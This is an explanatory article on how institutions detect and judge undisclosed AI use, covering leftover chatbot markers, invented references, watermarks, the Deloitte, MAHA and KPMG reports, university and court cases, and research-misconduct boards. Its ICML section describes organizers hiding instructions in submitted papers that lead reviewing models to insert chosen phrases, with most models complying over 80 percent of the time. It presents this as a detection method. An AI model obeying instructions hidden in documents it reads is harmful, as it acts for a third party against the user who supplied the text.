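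| Planted phrase | A model read a marked file and its output reached the document | The author noticed the hidden instruction and quoted it | They find the instruction and remove it |
| Leftover chatbot text or code | Some text or a link came out of a chatbot | The author copied it from someone else's document | They delete it in one edit |
| Watermark | A particular company's model produced much of the wording | The model only translated or polished the text | They paraphrase it away |
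| Version history | How the text grew, and when | The author drafted in another program | They export the text to a new file, or retype a chatbot's answer |
| Invented reference | Nobody opened the source | The author copied a faulty reference from elsewhere | They replace it without notice |
| File metadata | Which program made the file, and when | An office template or converter filled in the details | They convert the file or edit the fields |

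An admission should rank first only if it is specific, since "we used AI" doesn't establish what the AI did. A specific admission ranks above logs because it can cover work done on a private account, which an employer's logs would miss. Logs give more detail and let an investigator compare the model's answers with the finished document. A log from the organization's servers is much stronger evidence than a screenshot.

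Leftover text is whatever a user forgets to delete, such as a placeholder for the author's name. Chatbots can also leave code behind. ChatGPT attaches internal labels to its sources, and these sometimes remain when a user copies the answer. The Decoder describes one kind of label that has appeared since February 2025. *Signs of AI writing*, Wikipedia's guide for volunteer editors, treats such code as an unambiguous sign of AI use. The editors are more careful about the tracking tag that ChatGPT may add to a web address. The tag makes it nearly certain that someone used ChatGPT, but that person may only have been looking for a source for a sentence they had already written.

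A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices. The AI company uses a secret key to make the model favor certain words, and a program with the key checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini app this way since 2024. The check needs a fairly long passage, and the absence of a watermark is weak evidence against AI use because many models don't add one.

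Google Docs and the online version of Word automatically save earlier versions of a document, which can show that a long passage was pasted in all at once. The passage may be a chatbot's work, but people also paste from their own notes, so the next step is to ask for the notes.

Metadata is information stored in a file about the file itself, such as its creation date. ChatGPT often builds Word files with python-docx, a free programming library whose name appears as the author by default. Many offices use the same library to produce forms and letters, so the name is only a reason to ask questions.

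### What an invented reference proves

If a ministry's report cites an article that doesn't exist, whoever added the reference can't have read the article, and anyone who reviewed the report either didn't look it up or let it stand. This is true whether a chatbot or a researcher made up the reference.

Carelessness of this kind is often a breach in itself. ICLR, for example, forbids false or misleading claims under a rule separate from its disclosure rule. An accuser who finds an invented reference can rely on the rule against false claims without proving that AI was used.

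A false reference is less reliable as evidence of AI use because people also cite works that don't exist. Before ChatGPT, hundreds of papers cited "The art of writing a scientific article", a made-up paper that a publisher had used as a sample reference in its template. Wikipedia's editors describe a fault in the site's editing software that inserted references to irrelevant medical papers between 2018 and 2023, including one about rat livers in a list of Disney television films.

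Real references don't show that a document was written without AI, either. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students edit Wikipedia, scanned 3,078 articles with the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178. Staff spent a month reviewing the flagged articles and found fake sources in only 7 percent, fewer than they had expected, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

That figure gives a rough likelihood ratio when combined with a guess at how often human-written articles contain a fake source. If one in 1,000 did, a fake source would be 70 times as likely in an AI-written article, and finding one would raise a 10 percent prior to about 89 percent. Finding none would give a ratio of 0.93, which barely changes the prior. If one in 100 human-written articles contained a fake source, the ratio for finding one would fall to 7.

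An accuser can strengthen the inference by checking whether:

- the reference combines a real author and journal with a plausible but nonexistent title, or has an identifier that leads to an unrelated article;
- the same wrong reference appears in any earlier document, since a match from 2015 would point to copying;
- the document also contains invented quotations or leftover chatbot code;
- the institution's reports from before ChatGPT contain similar errors.

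### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told media outlets that the 237-page final report was "full of fabricated references", according to Fortune (2025).

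On August 22, 2025, a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* asked about four of the sources in Deloitte's report. Two were books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. According to correspondence released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), Deloitte drafted a press statement that afternoon saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". In a letter that evening, it assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist pointed out that the report attributed a judge's words to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

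Deloitte gave a fuller explanation on September 2, in a letter that the Australian Department of Finance (2025) later released. The finance department was considering whether the matter had to be dealt with under the firm's government contract. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze computer code. Near the end of the job, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own chatbot, to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete a source list and draft citations in line with a style guide. Deloitte wrote that the tools had introduced errors and that its reviewers had caught only some of them.

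On this account, a critic who inferred from the false references that AI wrote the report would have been wrong, because the AI had worked only on the citations and one summary. But some of the corrections fit the account poorly. Deloitte replaced a nonexistent article about social security, attributed to Carolyn Adams, with a real article by Adams about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. Someone repairing a garbled title would not normally end up with an article on another subject.

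Deloitte had also told the Department of Finance that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. Deputy secretary Tania Rishniw disputes this in a further release from the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), writing that "at no point" had Deloitte attributed the errors to AI. Rishniw asked for the return of the final installment, A$97,587.11, because the payment depended on a report of professional quality and Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte repaid the money, less than a quarter of the contract's value, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

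The revised report included a new disclosure, and Rudge said AI use was no longer a "strong hypothesis" because Deloitte had "issued a confession" (press article reproduced in *Deloitte AI report*, 2025). But the disclosure covered only the code-analysis tool, which the department had approved. The admission about the citations was in the September 2 letter, which outsiders could not read until the Department of Finance released it. In an apology on October 14, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for failures of review and oversight but did not mention AI.

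The employment department's staff also checked the report's footnotes. They found many mistakes that a person could easily have made, such as swapping the first names of two accounting scholars. They marked footnote 133 as accurate because the web page it cited existed. But the address in the footnote ended with the department's domain name and "+2", repeated three times. This looks like a label copied from a list of sources in a ChatGPT answer. If so, it was better evidence of AI use than any of the false titles, but the staff passed over it because they were looking for errors.

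### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published the MAHA report on childhood chronic disease. A week later the news outlet NOTUS reported that at least seven of its citations were faulty. Four cited papers that didn't exist and three misrepresented real ones, according to Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*. The citation for one invented paper, on teenagers' mental health, had an identifier that led nowhere and a journal volume and issue that led to a different article by different people. Harold Farber, listed as lead author of a paper on asthma drugs, denied writing it or ever working with the other people named, according to Undark's *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025).

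*The Washington Post* then found "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT uses for its sources, in some of the report's web links. The *Post*'s article, which Marler reproduces in *MAHA and AI*, calls the marker a definitive sign that someone had used AI to collect the research. That seems right, because even if a researcher copied a link from somebody else's notes, that person had used ChatGPT. But the marker doesn't establish who wrote the report's prose.

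Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, blamed "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to the health department, which didn't respond to Tuquero. The commission's corrections undercut that explanation because they changed a claim, which fixing a formatting error wouldn't have required. The original report said doctors overprescribe in 25 to 40 percent of mild asthma cases, while the new version gave no figures and said only that there was evidence of overprescription.

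The revisions also removed one of the "oaicite" markers, according to The Daily Beast. Law360 reports that the new versions had no correction notes and introduced new errors. Readers can still examine the original in an archive. The marker makes AI use close to certain, but anyone alleging undisclosed use would still have to name a rule requiring the commission to disclose it. The experts who spoke to Law360 were more troubled by the lack of checking, a criticism that doesn't depend on a disclosure rule.

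### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG, another of the Big Four, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. The report describes companies that supposedly use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June 2026 GPTZero's investigators concluded that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. GPTZero has an interest in finding fabrications because it sells Hallucination Check, a tool that looks for false references. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* ends by inviting readers to try the tool.

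Not all of the remaining 40 citations were invented. GPTZero's table labels 16 "hallucination" and 12 "unsure", usually because the title was wrong but a likely source existed. Another 12 were too vague to judge. Hallucination Check flags any citation it can't verify online, and GPTZero acknowledges that this gives the tool a higher false positive rate than the company's detector. KPMG also used the short citation style common among consultants, which makes sources harder to trace. Some of the likely sources were in German or Spanish, so a person might have translated or shortened their titles.

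GPTZero's better argument is that the citations repeatedly paraphrase titles, name a topic or company where the author should be, and repeat the same information in several fields. People make each of these mistakes now and then, but seldom so consistently. The text had similar problems, such as using a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company as evidence that the company had AI agents, though the release doesn't mention AI. GPTZero's detector also rated several case studies as probably AI-generated, but this adds little evidence because the passages were short and GPTZero chose them.

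A reader can check a false citation, unlike a detector score, without trusting the company that found it. The *Financial Times* contacted organizations in the case studies of a KPMG report, and Swissinfo carries its article as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. The Swiss bank UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways said its entry was "not accurate", and Transport for London called its entry "misleading". These replies show that the report was wrong, but not how the errors arose. KPMG took the report off its websites and began an investigation, but did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The AI Incident Database still lists the AI system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed.

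AI use is the most likely explanation, but without an admission or a log it remains an inference. It is also unclear which firm is responsible. KPMG International published the global report, while national firms issued versions with their own forewords and contact details. Anyone accusing the Belgian firm, for example, would have to show that it did more than republish the global report.

### ICML's planted instructions

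ICML's organizers hid an instruction in each paper telling models to put two randomly drawn phrases in the review, so they didn't have to rely on reviewers leaving chatbot text behind by accident. When they tested the instruction shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models followed it more than 80 percent of the time.

Choosing the phrases at random makes a coincidental match very unlikely. Suppose an honest reviewer's text happened to include ten of the 170,000 phrases in the organizers' dictionary. The chance that both phrases drawn for that paper were among the ten is about 1 in 300 million. Across 80,000 such reviews, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 4,000. Unlike a detector's false positive rate, ICML's error rate comes from a random draw that doesn't depend on how anyone writes.

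Agarwal and colleagues did not use generic AI detectors, and they stress that a match proved only that a model had helped with the review at some point. That was enough to show a violation of the no-AI rule these reviewers had accepted. ICML's more permissive policy would have required evidence about what the model did.

The organizers deleted all 795 flagged reviews, which came from 506 people. For the 51 people who had the phrases in more than half of their reviews, the organizers also deleted the rest and removed them from the reviewer pool. Because 398 of the 506 were reviewing in return for having their own work considered, the organizers also rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions. ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned reviewers that breaking the rules could lead to the rejection of their own submissions. Some reviewers later wrote to accept responsibility, which is further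 evidence that the method worked. But the rejections also affected any co-authors of those papers, whom the trap had not caught breaking the rules.

Only someone who supplies a document that the suspect will give to a model can set this trap. A ministry could hide a phrase in the briefing papers it sends to a consultant, and an applicant could hide one in a letter to a ministry. ICML's reviewers had agreed to the rule beforehand, but an official who had made no such promise could fairly object to hidden instructions in an application.

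### How outsiders get the records

Outsiders usually need someone else's records to learn how an institution made a document. Freedom of information laws let anyone request documents that public bodies hold. They seldom apply directly to private firms, but Deloitte's letters became public because two government departments had received them. The departments blacked out many names but left in the dates, the tools and the explanations. In 2025 *New Scientist* used the UK's law to obtain ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary.

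KPMG wrote its report to promote its own services, so no government client held a file on it. Records requests about the MAHA report face other obstacles, because US public records law lets agencies withhold many internal drafts and doesn't cover the president's closest advisers. Requests are most likely to succeed if they name specific records, such as the contract, a list of approved AI tools, the staff's checks of the references, and correspondence with the contractor after the first complaint.

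A contract can give a client access to information that the public lacks. The Department of Finance sought information from Deloitte while considering whether the errors were a "Significant Event" under the firm's government supply agreement. Deloitte argued that the errors had no material adverse effect of the kind that clause covered. A clause about AI use would avoid this argument by requiring the contractor to declare each use, keep its prompts and drafts for a set period, and hand them over on request.

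Legislators and auditors can also ask about AI use. In October 2025 the Australian Senate's Education and Employment Legislation Committee questioned the employment department about the use of AI in the Deloitte report and by the department's other consultants, according to the committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025). By December the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Government auditors can usually demand a department's records without waiting for a complaint, though they choose what to audit.

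Critics can sometimes get a private firm's records through a lawsuit. In American and English civil cases, each side generally has to preserve relevant documents once it expects a lawsuit, and later hand them over to the other side. These can include drafts and chatbot logs. But the critic needs a legal claim, which a client who paid for a defective report might have but most readers don't.

All of these routes take weeks or months, and some evidence disappears sooner. Companies replace faulty files, and chatbot providers often erase deleted conversations within about a month. A critic should save a dated copy of the document before contacting the institution, and ask it in the first message to keep its drafts and logs.

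## How universities and research bodies decide cases

Universities frequently hear accusations of undisclosed AI use, mostly against students, and have developed detailed procedures for them. The university is usually both accuser and judge in these cases, but they involve the same questions as accusations against institutions, such as who must prove the charge and what evidence the accused can see.

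### What universities owe an accused student

Students in England and Wales who have used up their university's internal appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education. The OIA considers whether the university followed its procedures and reached a reasonable decision. It does not re-mark essays or decide whether a student cheated, but it can recommend that the university hear the case again.

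The OIA's *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*, a note to universities based on its casework, puts the burden of proof on the university. The student doesn't have to disprove the charge, and the standard is the balance of probabilities. The OIA expects a university to:

1. Tell the student in writing what they may have done, how it would break the assessment rules, and why the university suspects it.
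2. Send the student all the relevant evidence, including any detector report, with enough notice to prepare a reply.
3. Ask how the student produced the work, and invite them to supply notes and drafts.
4. Explain what it thinks a file's metadata shows, or which earlier essays it is comparing with the new one, so that the student can respond.
5. Give clear reasons for its finding and for rejecting any lighter penalty, and keep records that make an appeal possible.

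The OIA recommends that universities identify which part of an essay raised suspicion, because a student told only that software flagged it can't tell whether the university suspects one paragraph or the whole text. It also asks universities to consider whether the suspicion comes from a writing style that reflects a disability or a second language. Either might also explain why a student misunderstood what the rules allowed, which is relevant to whether the student broke them even when nobody disputes that the student used AI.

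The OIA does not ban detector reports or specify how much weight they carry. Decision-makers must understand the software's strengths and limits and weigh its result against other evidence. That evidence often comes from a viva, an interview that tests whether the student understands the submitted work.

The OIA asks universities to allow for the time since the student finished the work, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that 80 percent of students who had a chatbot write their essay fail the viva, as do 20 percent of students who wrote their own. Failing has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the university waits months and 40 percent of honest students now fail, while the other rate stays at 80 percent, the ratio drops to 2. If a detector flag left the probability of AI use at 49 percent, failing an early viva would raise it to about 79 percent, and failing a late one would raise it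 to about 66 percent. A late viva is still useful because what a student remembers has little to do with the prose features that can mislead a detector.

### Four complaints

In July 2025 the OIA published several case summaries, including CS072502 in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that also scores text for AI writing, had identified substantial AI content in an international student's coursework. After a viva, the university decided that the student had not shown a good understanding of the work or shown that they wrote it. It gave a mark of zero and required a resubmission. The student replied that a long time had passed, and that they had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, believing the rules allowed it for students whose first language was not English.

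The OIA upheld the complaint. The university had not shared any of its evidence before the viva, invited the student to reply as its own procedures required, or asked how the student worked on the assignment. It had also failed to explain its finding, its choice of penalty or its rejection of the appeal. Its wording wrongly put the burden of proof on the student, who under the OIA's note doesn't have to show that they wrote the work.

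The university did better in case CS072503, a plain example of undisclosed AI use. A student admitted during a viva that AI had helped write their dissertation, but had not declared this on the submission form, which asked about any AI use. The panel also considered the student's draft notes and replies, and the university had drawn the student's attention to the AI rules in an earlier misconduct case. The student complained of getting no credit for honesty, but the OIA found the mark of zero proportionate.

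In case CS072504, a university claimed that an international student had admitted in a viva to translating and paraphrasing texts with AI. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) read the transcript and found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms. The university's panel had not asked for notes or drafts, although this was part of its procedures, and had not considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA recommended a fresh hearing on the AI charge. It let stand a separate finding of collusion, because another person's help had gone beyond what the proofreading policy allowed.

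In case CS072505, Turnitin had flagged a postgraduate's essay, which also contained references that didn't exist. The student blamed poor record-keeping across many sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university treated the false references as a strong sign of AI use and failed the student on the module. The university may have been right, but the OIA was concerned that it had not explained why it found the drafts and the student's account unpersuasive. The university conceded that its decision lacked detail and offered to reconsider, and the student accepted.

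None of these outcomes depended on Turnitin's accuracy. The OIA acknowledges that students who receive a light penalty may be less likely to complain to it, so its caseload probably overrepresents cases with severe penalties.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

American courts also concentrate on procedure. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, attended Adelphi University, a private university in New York, through a support program that gave him a tutor. In November 2024 he submitted a history essay written with the tutor's help. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100 percent. Newby denied using AI to write the essay and sent the university results from two other detectors, Grammarly and ZeroGPT, that his parents had run. Both gave a 0 percent chance that AI wrote it.

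Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, sent Newby a notice that "Oelze has found you responsible" and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The office had treated the report from Oelze, Newby's professor, as the judgment. Oelze was surprised and wrote to Newby that he had expected LaCombe's team to make its own decision, and that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed to LaCombe, who rejected the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty had found that the evidence met the university's standards.

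Newby sued, and in January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber of the Supreme Court, Nassau County, a New York trial court, ruled for him in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). She denied Adelphi's motion to dismiss and, in the same decision, granted Newby's petition without requiring a formal answer from the university, because the papers already set out the facts. She annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record, but did not grant the tuition refund he had also requested.

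Marber gave several reasons:

- Oelze's email undermined the report on which the whole case rested.
- Adelphi's code of conduct promised students an adviser of their choice, and Newby had not had one.
- The code required findings to rest on a preponderance of the relevant information, but LaCombe had not considered the contrary detector results.
- LaCombe had decided both the case and the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

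Marber's reading of the email is open to question because Oelze never wrote that he had changed his mind about the essay. Her other reasons are stronger. According to Newsday, Adelphi argued that Turnitin was reliable and that Oelze had also relied on the essay's content and ten years of grading. Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin was reliable or who wrote the essay.

Adelphi could have weighed the parents' results and still found against Newby, but an officer can't know how much such evidence matters without looking at it. Suppose the other detectors miss 40 percent of AI texts and correctly clear 90 percent of human ones. A clean result from one of them has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, which would roughly halve the odds that AI wrote the essay. That is a modest correction to a flag with a ratio of 97.

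### Where institutions have won

In *Harris v. Adams*, the parents of a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts sued after the school punished him for using AI on a history project. Turnitin had flagged his script for the project. The teacher checked the document's revision history, which showed that he had spent about 52 minutes in it, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours in theirs. The script also cited books that did not exist. The parents argued that the school had no clear rule against what their son did. In November 2024 a federal magistrate judge refused to order the school to change his grade while the lawsuit continued. The judge found it hard to believe that a student would think it honest to paste in AI text without credit.

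The preliminary ruling on the family's chance of winning did not depend on the detector. The time record and the invented books were independent of prose style, so they could confirm the flag in a way a second detector could not.

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health policy, over an exam he took remotely in August 2024 under rules that forbade AI. Faculty members who suspected he had used it compared his answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. They pointed to similarities in structure and to an unusual abbreviation. Yang denied using AI and went to court, but the university has prevailed.

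An examiner who compares a suspect's answer with ChatGPT's should also compare other students' answers as a control, because ChatGPT and a well-prepared student will both give standard answers to a standard question. If half of the honest answers resemble ChatGPT's as closely as the suspect's does, the resemblance has a likelihood ratio of at most 2. A shared error or strange abbreviation is stronger evidence because few honest students would produce it.

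Public institutions such as Hingham High School and the University of Minnesota owe students due process under the US Constitution, which generally requires notice of the charge and a chance to respond. Adelphi is private, so Newby had to rely on the university's own rules. Whether the institution is public or private, American judges usually defer to educators on academic questions. Another 2026 decision from the New York State courts limits judges to deciding whether the college broadly followed its own procedures and whether it acted arbitrarily or in bad faith.

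Under this deference, a university that follows its rules and explains its decision can win with mediocre evidence, and it can lose despite good evidence if it ignores the student's reply. A university's win in court therefore doesn't prove that the student used AI. Judges elsewhere may examine the evidence more closely. SUHF's *Avvikande språkanvändning* (2024), a workshop paper from the association of Swedish universities, discusses a case in which an administrative appeal court lifted a student's suspension. The accusers had relied partly on a mismatch between the assignment and the student's earlier writing, and the association chose the case for what it shows about the standard of proof.

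### The American rule on research misconduct

A federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93, covers allegations of misconduct in research funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. The accused researcher's institution investigates, and the Office of Research Integrity reviews the result. Institutions have had to apply the current version of the regulation, issued in 2024, since January 2026.

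The federal rule defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and does not list undisclosed AI use. Plagiarism means appropriating another person's ideas, processes, results or words without credit. A chatbot is not a person, though its output may copy from one. A scientist who hides that ChatGPT wrote a paper may break the journal's rules without committing federal research misconduct. Publishing data that a chatbot invented carries a much greater risk of a misconduct finding.

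The institution must prove three things by a preponderance of the evidence:

- the researcher fabricated, falsified or plagiarized;
- this was a significant departure from accepted practice in the field;
- the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

Honest error is not misconduct. The institution bears the burden of proof throughout, but it must give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error that the researcher presents. In practice, the researcher should produce some evidence of a mistake, and the institution must then show that recklessness or intent is still the more likely explanation.

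The 2024 version defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The word "known" could decide many AI cases. A researcher who had never used a chatbot might plausibly have said in 2023 that they didn't realize it could invent results. That excuse is much weaker in 2026, and weaker still for someone whose university has trained them on the subject.

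Under the 2005 version of the rule, an institution could treat a lack of adequate records as evidence of misconduct if the researcher had recklessly failed to keep them and had departed significantly from accepted practice. The current version limits this to researchers who intentionally or knowingly destroyed records after learning of the allegation, or who claim to have the records but refuse to hand them over.

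When a chatbot log documents the disputed research, a scientist who deletes it the day after receiving notice has given the institution evidence of misconduct, but routinely deleting old chats is not such evidence. This distinction is sensible because even careful people lose records, but few innocent people destroy records that could clear them.

### Invented references before the Nordic boards

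Norway, Denmark and Sweden have national bodies that decide research misconduct cases, and all three have dealt with references to works that don't exist. Norway's appeal body, Granskingsutvalget, explained its reasoning most fully in *Uttalelse i klagesak* (2026). A doctoral candidate and her supervisor had published two articles containing six fictitious references. They suggested that repeated revision, translation or language editing had caused the errors. Their institution checked with the editing firm, which said it was careful about altering references and returned all its work with tracked changes.

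The institution's ethics committee did not believe the authors. It found a clear preponderance of probability that AI had caused the errors, and held both guilty of misconduct. Norwegian regulations require this standard, which is stricter than the bare balance of probabilities, for the facts behind a misconduct finding. The candidate appealed and denied using AI.

In March 2026 the national body cleared the candidate of misconduct. It thought nobody had clearly shown how the errors arose, but it based its decision on how much the references mattered to the research. For four of the six, the authors had supplied the real works they said they had meant to cite, and they had to change only one word of the text. The false references therefore had little effect on the account of earlier research. The national body found a breach of good citation practice, though not a serious one, and held that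 the candidate had been negligent in missing the errors, however they had arisen.

Denmark's board reached a different result in the case of Hans Bonde, a sports historian at the University of Copenhagen. He submitted a manuscript whose introduction contained ten fictitious passages and references made with AI, including a work by "John Doe", according to the University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*. The journal's editor spotted the errors, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript. In May 2025 the board found that he had committed misconduct through at least gross negligence, according to B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026). Nobody disputed that he had used AI, so the argument was over how serious the error was.

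In February 2025 the same board had cleared researchers whose grant application contained AI-generated references. The board called the references fabrication but found that the researchers were not grossly negligent, because they had not written the sections concerned and had followed their institution's guidelines for reviewing the application. Bonde, by contrast, had put the text into his own manuscript, and the board also gave weight to his long experience.

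Bonde admits a mistake but denies misconduct. His lawyer has asked the board to reopen the case, citing a legal opinion which argues that "data" in the Danish law means the material under study, not background literature (University Post, *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling*, 2026). Thomas Riis, a law professor at Copenhagen, disagrees, arguing that the law's drafting history calls for a broad reading. Bonde's lawyer also objects that the board worked entirely in writing, without hearing Bonde speak, and gave too little weight to his documented personal difficulties at the time.

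His argument from consistency is harder to answer. In December 2025 the board found 38 instances of plagiarism in a doctoral thesis but no misconduct, partly because most were in a background chapter. Bonde's errors were also in an introduction, and they were never published. Still, the Norwegian authors could point to real works behind most of their false references, and a reference to John Doe is harder to explain as a garbled version of a real one.

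Sweden's National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct has found misconduct in some cases and not in others. It found misconduct in a Lund University doctoral thesis with 14 fabricated references, according to Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*. The thesis author denied using AI, blamed stress and reference software, and pointed out that the in-text citations were correct. The author kept the doctorate.

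The board dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, over her book *The AI Paradox*. The complaint alleged hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and described the problems as "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). Swedish law defines misconduct as a serious departure from good research practice, through fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, committed intentionally or through gross negligence. A book can contain faulty references without its author having committed misconduct, so the dismissal does not prove that the references were sound. It also gives no support for calling them fabricated.

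| Case | Disputed material | AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, February 2025 | References in a grant application | Established | Fabrication but no misconduct |
| Denmark, May 2025 (Bonde) | Ten passages and references in an unpublished manuscript | Undisputed | Misconduct |
| Norway, March 2026 | Six references in two articles | Denied and not established | Breach but no misconduct |
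| Sweden (Lund thesis) | 14 references in a thesis | Denied | Misconduct |
| Sweden, 2026 (Dignum) | References in a book | Complaint alleged it | Dismissed |

These decisions depended less on evidence of AI use than on who had the job of checking the references, how careless they had been and how much the false material affected the research. The board cleared the Danish grant applicants although AI had produced their references, and the Lund author lost despite denying any use of AI.

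Research misconduct rules also don't cover many of the documents that institutions produce. A Lund professor who was an outside expert on a researcher's application to Uppsala University submitted an opinion that discussed ten articles, eight of which didn't exist. According to the applicant, the professor said she had generated an AI review to see how bad one could be and had attached it by mistake. Flamman's *Regeringens utredare lät AI-tjänst fabricera utlåtande* reports that the Swedish board closed the complaint because it did not concern research, and that Lund declined to investigate. The head of her department said the attachment had played no part in the assessment.

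*Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* (Universitetsläraren, 2026) reports that the Swedish Higher Education Authority pointed to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen, who supervise individual officials, as the responsible body. The professor objected that a body able to examine this kind of error would end up examining every mistake in a letter or document. The worry is fair, but the opinion was meant to help decide someone's career. Anyone who accuses a university over an administrative document, such as a reference or a policy, may likewise find that no misconduct board will hear the complaint.

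### Dartmouth's review of its provost

When the accused is a senior officer, a university may set up a special inquiry. In September 2026, Dartmouth's president, Sian Beilock, convened a committee of four Dartmouth professors and a trustee to review the AI use of her provost, Santiago Schnell. The committee compared each publication's rules with his emails and with logs from Dartmouth's own Claude account. It did not run his work through Pangram or any other AI tool, according to Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026).

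The logs concerned a chemistry paper of which Schnell was the sole author. They showed him asking Claude to correct the paper's files and to write a mock referee report. In one message he told Claude, "I asked ChatGPT to write a version of the response". The journal required authors to disclose AI use of this kind, and he had disclosed none. Schnell told Beilock that he had relied on instructions from before 2025 and that his use had not required disclosure under the newer instructions, but that disclosing it would have been best. The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. When Schnell wrote to the journal in October, he mentioned ChatGPT but not Claude.

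The journal's rule depended on what Schnell had asked the chatbots to do, which the student newspaper's 96 percent scan could not have shown. The committee also found that he had broken the *Washington Post*'s rules with an opinion piece.

The committee looked only at writings for which it had a publisher's rule, some record of AI use, and a missing or incomplete disclosure. Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since joining Dartmouth, and two violations in a sample chosen this way can't show how often he broke the rules in the rest.

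Schnell gave the committee his college laptop but not the logs from his personal chatbot accounts, and he did not meet with its members. The committee reported this as insufficient cooperation and acknowledged that the missing material might have added to its findings. It did not treat the refusal as proof of AI use. Under the federal research rule, refusing to hand over records one claims to have can count as evidence, but only if the records document the research in question. A personal account may contain medical or family information, so a fair request would cover only the chats about the disputed papers.

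The committee said it was not following Dartmouth's procedures for misconduct complaints and was not recommending discipline. Schnell resigned the next day. A review without formal charges can end a career, as a disciplinary hearing can, so institutions should offer the same notice of the evidence and chance to reply in both.

### Matching the response to the evidence

In all of these cases the institution had to choose what to do while it was still uncertain. The ladder of responses that Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose for journals and conferences requires more evidence at each step, but they don't specify what kind. The cases above suggest one way to fill it in for universities:

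| Response | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|
| No action | A flag on a short passage, or AI use that the rules permit |
| Request for clarification | A flag on a full document from a detector tested on similar writing |
| Request for a structured disclosure | A flag or a change of style, plus a rule that required a declaration |
| Human integrity review | Evidence unrelated to style, such as an invented reference or a revision history that doesn't fit the author's account |
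| Sanction | A log, a specific admission or several independent pieces of evidence, weighed after the accused has replied |

A structured disclosure names the task, the tool, the stage of work and the person who checked the result, which gives the institution specific claims to test. If an author declares that a model only corrected the grammar, for example, the institution can check that claim against drafts.

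Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also say the accused should receive a statement they can rebut, such as an estimated 0.38 probability of prohibited drafting, with a warning that the estimate is poorly calibrated for reviews under 300 words. The accused can then reply that the review was 200 words long, or that the estimate assumed too high a base rate. "The detector returned 0.87" gives them nothing to rebut. When the evidence is thin, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want the report to state that it is insufficient.

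Many universities do not require stronger evidence for heavier sanctions. The OIA expects the balance of probabilities in misconduct cases whether the penalty is a warning or expulsion, and the American research rule also uses a single standard. A single standard is easier to apply, and it prevents a panel from choosing a light penalty to make up for a weak case. Case CS072504 shows that panels can be tempted to do this. On evidence it couldn't explain, the panel let the student retake the module for full marks but also cut their overall degree mark by 10 percent.

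The case for raising the standard of proof with the severity of the penalty is that a wrongful expulsion does far more harm than an unnecessary workshop. A university that must use the balance of probabilities can get much of the same protection by requiring stronger kinds of evidence before a panel may consider expulsion.

The lower steps can also harm the accused. Adelphi only required Newby to attend a workshop, but he sued over the finding on his record. A request for clarification can also feel like an accusation, so universities should not attach a provisional mark of zero to it, and they should record it in the file as a question.

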